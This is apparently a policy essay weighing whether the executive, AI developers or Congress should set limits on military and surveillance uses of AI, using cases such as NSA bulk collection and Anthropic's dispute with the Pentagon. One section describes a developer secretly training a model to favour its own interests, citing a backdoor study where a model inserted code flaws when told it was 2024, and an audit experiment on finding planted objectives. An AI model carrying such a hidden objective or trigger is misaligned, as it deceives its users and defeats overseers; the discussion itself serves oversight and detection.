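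A developer could therefore give the state most of what Wei and Shu want and still keep its limits. Their design also forbids a model's output from triggering force directly, which would rule out much of what Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons does. They give authority to the "state" without saying which branch should have it, so a ban passed by Congress would also be state control. Their proposal supports public control over private control, but it gives the executive no special claim against Congress.

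### An unlawful order presented as lawful

The executive's claim to set the limits is weakest when its own lawyers have wrongly called something lawful. From 2006, a secret US court approved orders that made phone companies give the National Security Agency records of Americans' calls in bulk. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme. The following month, Congress voted to end the bulk collection.

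A contract for "any lawful use" would probably have let a model analyse those records for nine years, because the officials and judges responsible for deciding what was lawful had approved the programme. A developer whose contract explicitly banned mass surveillance would not have had to prove the programme illegal before objecting, but it would still have had to find out about it.

The courts and Congress did eventually stop the programme, as the executive's supporters could point out, but they acted after a leak. Elections can't restrain a use that voters don't know about, and secrecy also makes it harder to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

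The only check inside an agency may be the agency's own approval. The Defense Intelligence Agency required only its own approval before its staff searched a database of phone locations in the United States, according to the *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed together. Sania and colleagues found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies. One is human oversight that fails because users don't comply with it.

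One company's refusal may not stop an unlawful programme. USA Today reported in 2006 that Qwest, a phone company, had refused to give the National Security Agency its customers' call records without a court order. Larger companies reportedly complied, so the agency could still collect their customers' records. In 2008 Congress shielded companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance.

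### The case for developers

Anthropic argues that it knows where its models fail, that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible, and that it is free to decide what it sells.

The ACLU and CDT support the second argument. They call the Department's promise to use AI only lawfully "cold comfort", because so much surveillance is lawful. Their brief describes how the military bought phone locations from X-Mode, which collected them through other companies' apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. Another product, Locate X, lets a user draw a shape on a map, see every tracked phone inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. These records may not include names, but a model could match phones to people faster than an analyst can.

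The brief has good evidence that agencies buy this data. It has less evidence that they already use language models to profile whole populations, which it mostly presents as a future danger, though it cites a border agency's program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop. But even if the law is badly out of date, that shows only that someone should set a limit, not that a company should set it.

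Anthropic could claim the right to choose what it sells even if the law were up to date. Drug companies have similarly restricted sales of drugs for executions, which are legal in many US states. In 2016 Pfizer tightened its distribution because it objected to prisons using its products in lethal injections. Some states found other suppliers and passed laws to keep the suppliers' names secret, and in 2024 Alabama executed a man with nitrogen gas instead. The states could continue executions without Pfizer's products, but a military that depends on one model can't always continue so easily without it.

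Many of Anthropic's supporters in court seem to back a narrower claim than a right to set limits, namely that the government shouldn't punish a company for its opinions. People who disagree about military AI can agree on that. ACLU and CDT complain that the Department "punished" the company instead of just declining a deal. Hwang and Roland (2026), writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, but stressed that Congress had given the Department substantial power over supply-chain risks. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) was filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and three other groups. Retired senior officers also filed a brief, according to the D.C. Circuit.

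Thayer concedes that a company may decline government business, which brings AFPI fairly close to this view. The two sides still disagree about whether the Department may treat a partial refusal as a security risk. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling against it gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

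Other supporters defend the limits themselves. In October former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the petition. Foretek (2026) reports that, between them, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms to Catholic teaching.

### A blocked defence and a hidden loyalty

A developer's limit could also stop a country from defending itself. In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to attack Russia's fleet near Crimea with sea drones that used Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink did not cover the area. Musk later said he had refused an emergency request to switch it on there because SpaceX would have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He may have been right to fear escalation, but Ukraine was resisting an invasion, and it could not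 appeal one executive's decision or switch to a comparable service.

A limit set by a single developer is much less dangerous if the government has another supplier, but it also protects the public less, because the government can take its surveillance work to that supplier too. The limit can still do some good by delaying the use or by alerting legislators to what the government wants. Several senators introduced bills on military AI within four months of Anthropic's public refusal, though the timing doesn't prove a connection.

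A worse abuse would be for a developer to train a model to secretly serve the developer's interests. If a ministry used such a model to compare bids for a software contract, the model might favour its developer's bid without disclosing it. This would be harder to detect than a refusal. There is no public evidence that a major developer has done this, but it looks technically possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

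Inspectors can sometimes find a model's hidden objective if they have enough access. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave four teams a model with a planted objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only send the model requests did not. One experiment with one planted objective doesn't show that inspectors would catch a developer trying hard to hide something, but it does suggest that a government should ask for access to training data as well as to the model. A developer that wants the government to respect the limits it sets openly has little excuse for refusing security-cleared inspectors this access.

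According to Foretek (2026), AFPI opposed a rehearing in November and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. Those warnings are equally good reasons for public oversight of developers and for restraining a government that uses the same models.

### The case for Congress

If Congress sets the limits, the decision isn't left to the agency that wants to use a model or the company that sells it, both of which have a stake in the outcome. A statute can bind every agency and supplier, and voters can see who supported it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October to put "robust guardrails" in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy.

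The Senate Armed Services Committee had already written some into its version, which it finished in June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The text would:

- require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control;
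- make the systems keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets;
- write the Department's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, with standards for testing;
- set up a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses; and
- forbid the use of AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The third change would matter most for the problem of future law, because the Department could no longer drop the review by rewriting its own directive. But the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would do the testing.

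The committee's text would not settle Anthropic's dispute, because none of the reported provisions decides whether a developer may keep limits stricter than the law. The committee urges the Department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons, so Anthropic's limit would remain stricter than the law. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators' proposals, and it leaves out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also introduced bills, and the committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's. Another Senate bill, according to The Vanguard USA, covers incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

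If Congress passed this text, Anthropic would find it harder to argue that the law on autonomous weapons has not kept up with the technology. Anthropic could still decline to supply AI for these weapons, as Pfizer declined to supply drugs for executions.

### If Congress does not act

None of these rules was law in early December 2026. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. A Senate motion to begin debating its committee's version failed, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026). If Congress does not finish a bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. Congress has passed a defence authorisation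 bill every year for more than six decades, so it may well pass this one, but it could still drop the AI provisions.

Reed's text will have a better chance from January, when Democrats will control both chambers and he is in line to chair the Senate committee. But Democrats will hold only 56 Senate seats, and the president can veto a bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party has not agreed how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own powers.

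The Department is moving ahead without waiting for Congress. On 3 December it published a memo with milestones for setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, while support for the command in the defence bill looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. When Congress does nothing, the executive decides, together with whichever suppliers accept its terms, but that doesn't mean Congress has approved the result. The Senate's failed vote in July was on whether to debate the entire defence bill, so it is very weak evidence of senators' views on AI.

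A developer's limit deserves more respect during such a gap than after Congress has made a considered decision. But a developer can keep saying indefinitely that the law is out of date. It could address that concern by naming the law that would satisfy it. For example, Anthropic might promise to allow searches of purchased location data once a statute required a court order for each search. Voters could then tell whether the company was waiting for Congress to act or trying to make the decision itself.

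### Do reliability limits and moral limits deserve the same deference?

A developer's warning that its model is unreliable is a factual claim that others can test. The developer usually knows more than the customer about how the model fails, but may know less about where the customer will use it.

Suppose a model recognises 96 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. In an area with 50 military vehicles and 950 civilian ones, it flags 48 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones, so 28 per cent of the flagged vehicles are civilian. In an area with 500 of each, it flags 480 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so only 2 per cent of the flagged vehicles are civilian. The developer can measure the error rates, but a commander has to say which area the model will be used in.

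Neither figure is enough to determine whether the risk is acceptable, which also depends on how often people make the same mistake, what happens after the model flags a vehicle, and how much harm to civilians the law permits for the military gain. Public officials have a stronger claim than a company to make that judgment. They should give great weight to the developer's evidence, and they should have to show by testing that the model is good enough. A developer that limits a use because the model is unreliable should also state which test result would lift the limit. Otherwise it could hide a moral objection by repeatedly raising the standard.

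A moral limit needs a different defence, because Anthropic has no special expertise in whether the government should watch its own citizens, and its opinion deserves no more weight than anyone else's. It can still claim a right not to take part, much like a conscientious objector, who may refuse to fight but can't call off the war. That claim supports withholding its own work from a use it objects to, but not interfering with a system the military already relies on or trying to stop the military from buying from someone else. The comparison is weaker when Anthropic is the only supplier, because its refusal then removes a capability from the whole military.

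Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which it defended mainly on reliability, should therefore get more deference for now than its limit on surveillance.

The D.C. Circuit majority did not need to distinguish reliability objections from moral ones. According to Anthropic's petition, as reported by The Vanguard USA, the majority read the supply-chain law as one that "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Officials deciding how to respond still need to know the company's reason, because they can answer a reliability objection by testing the model, but a moral objection may mean they have to find another supplier.
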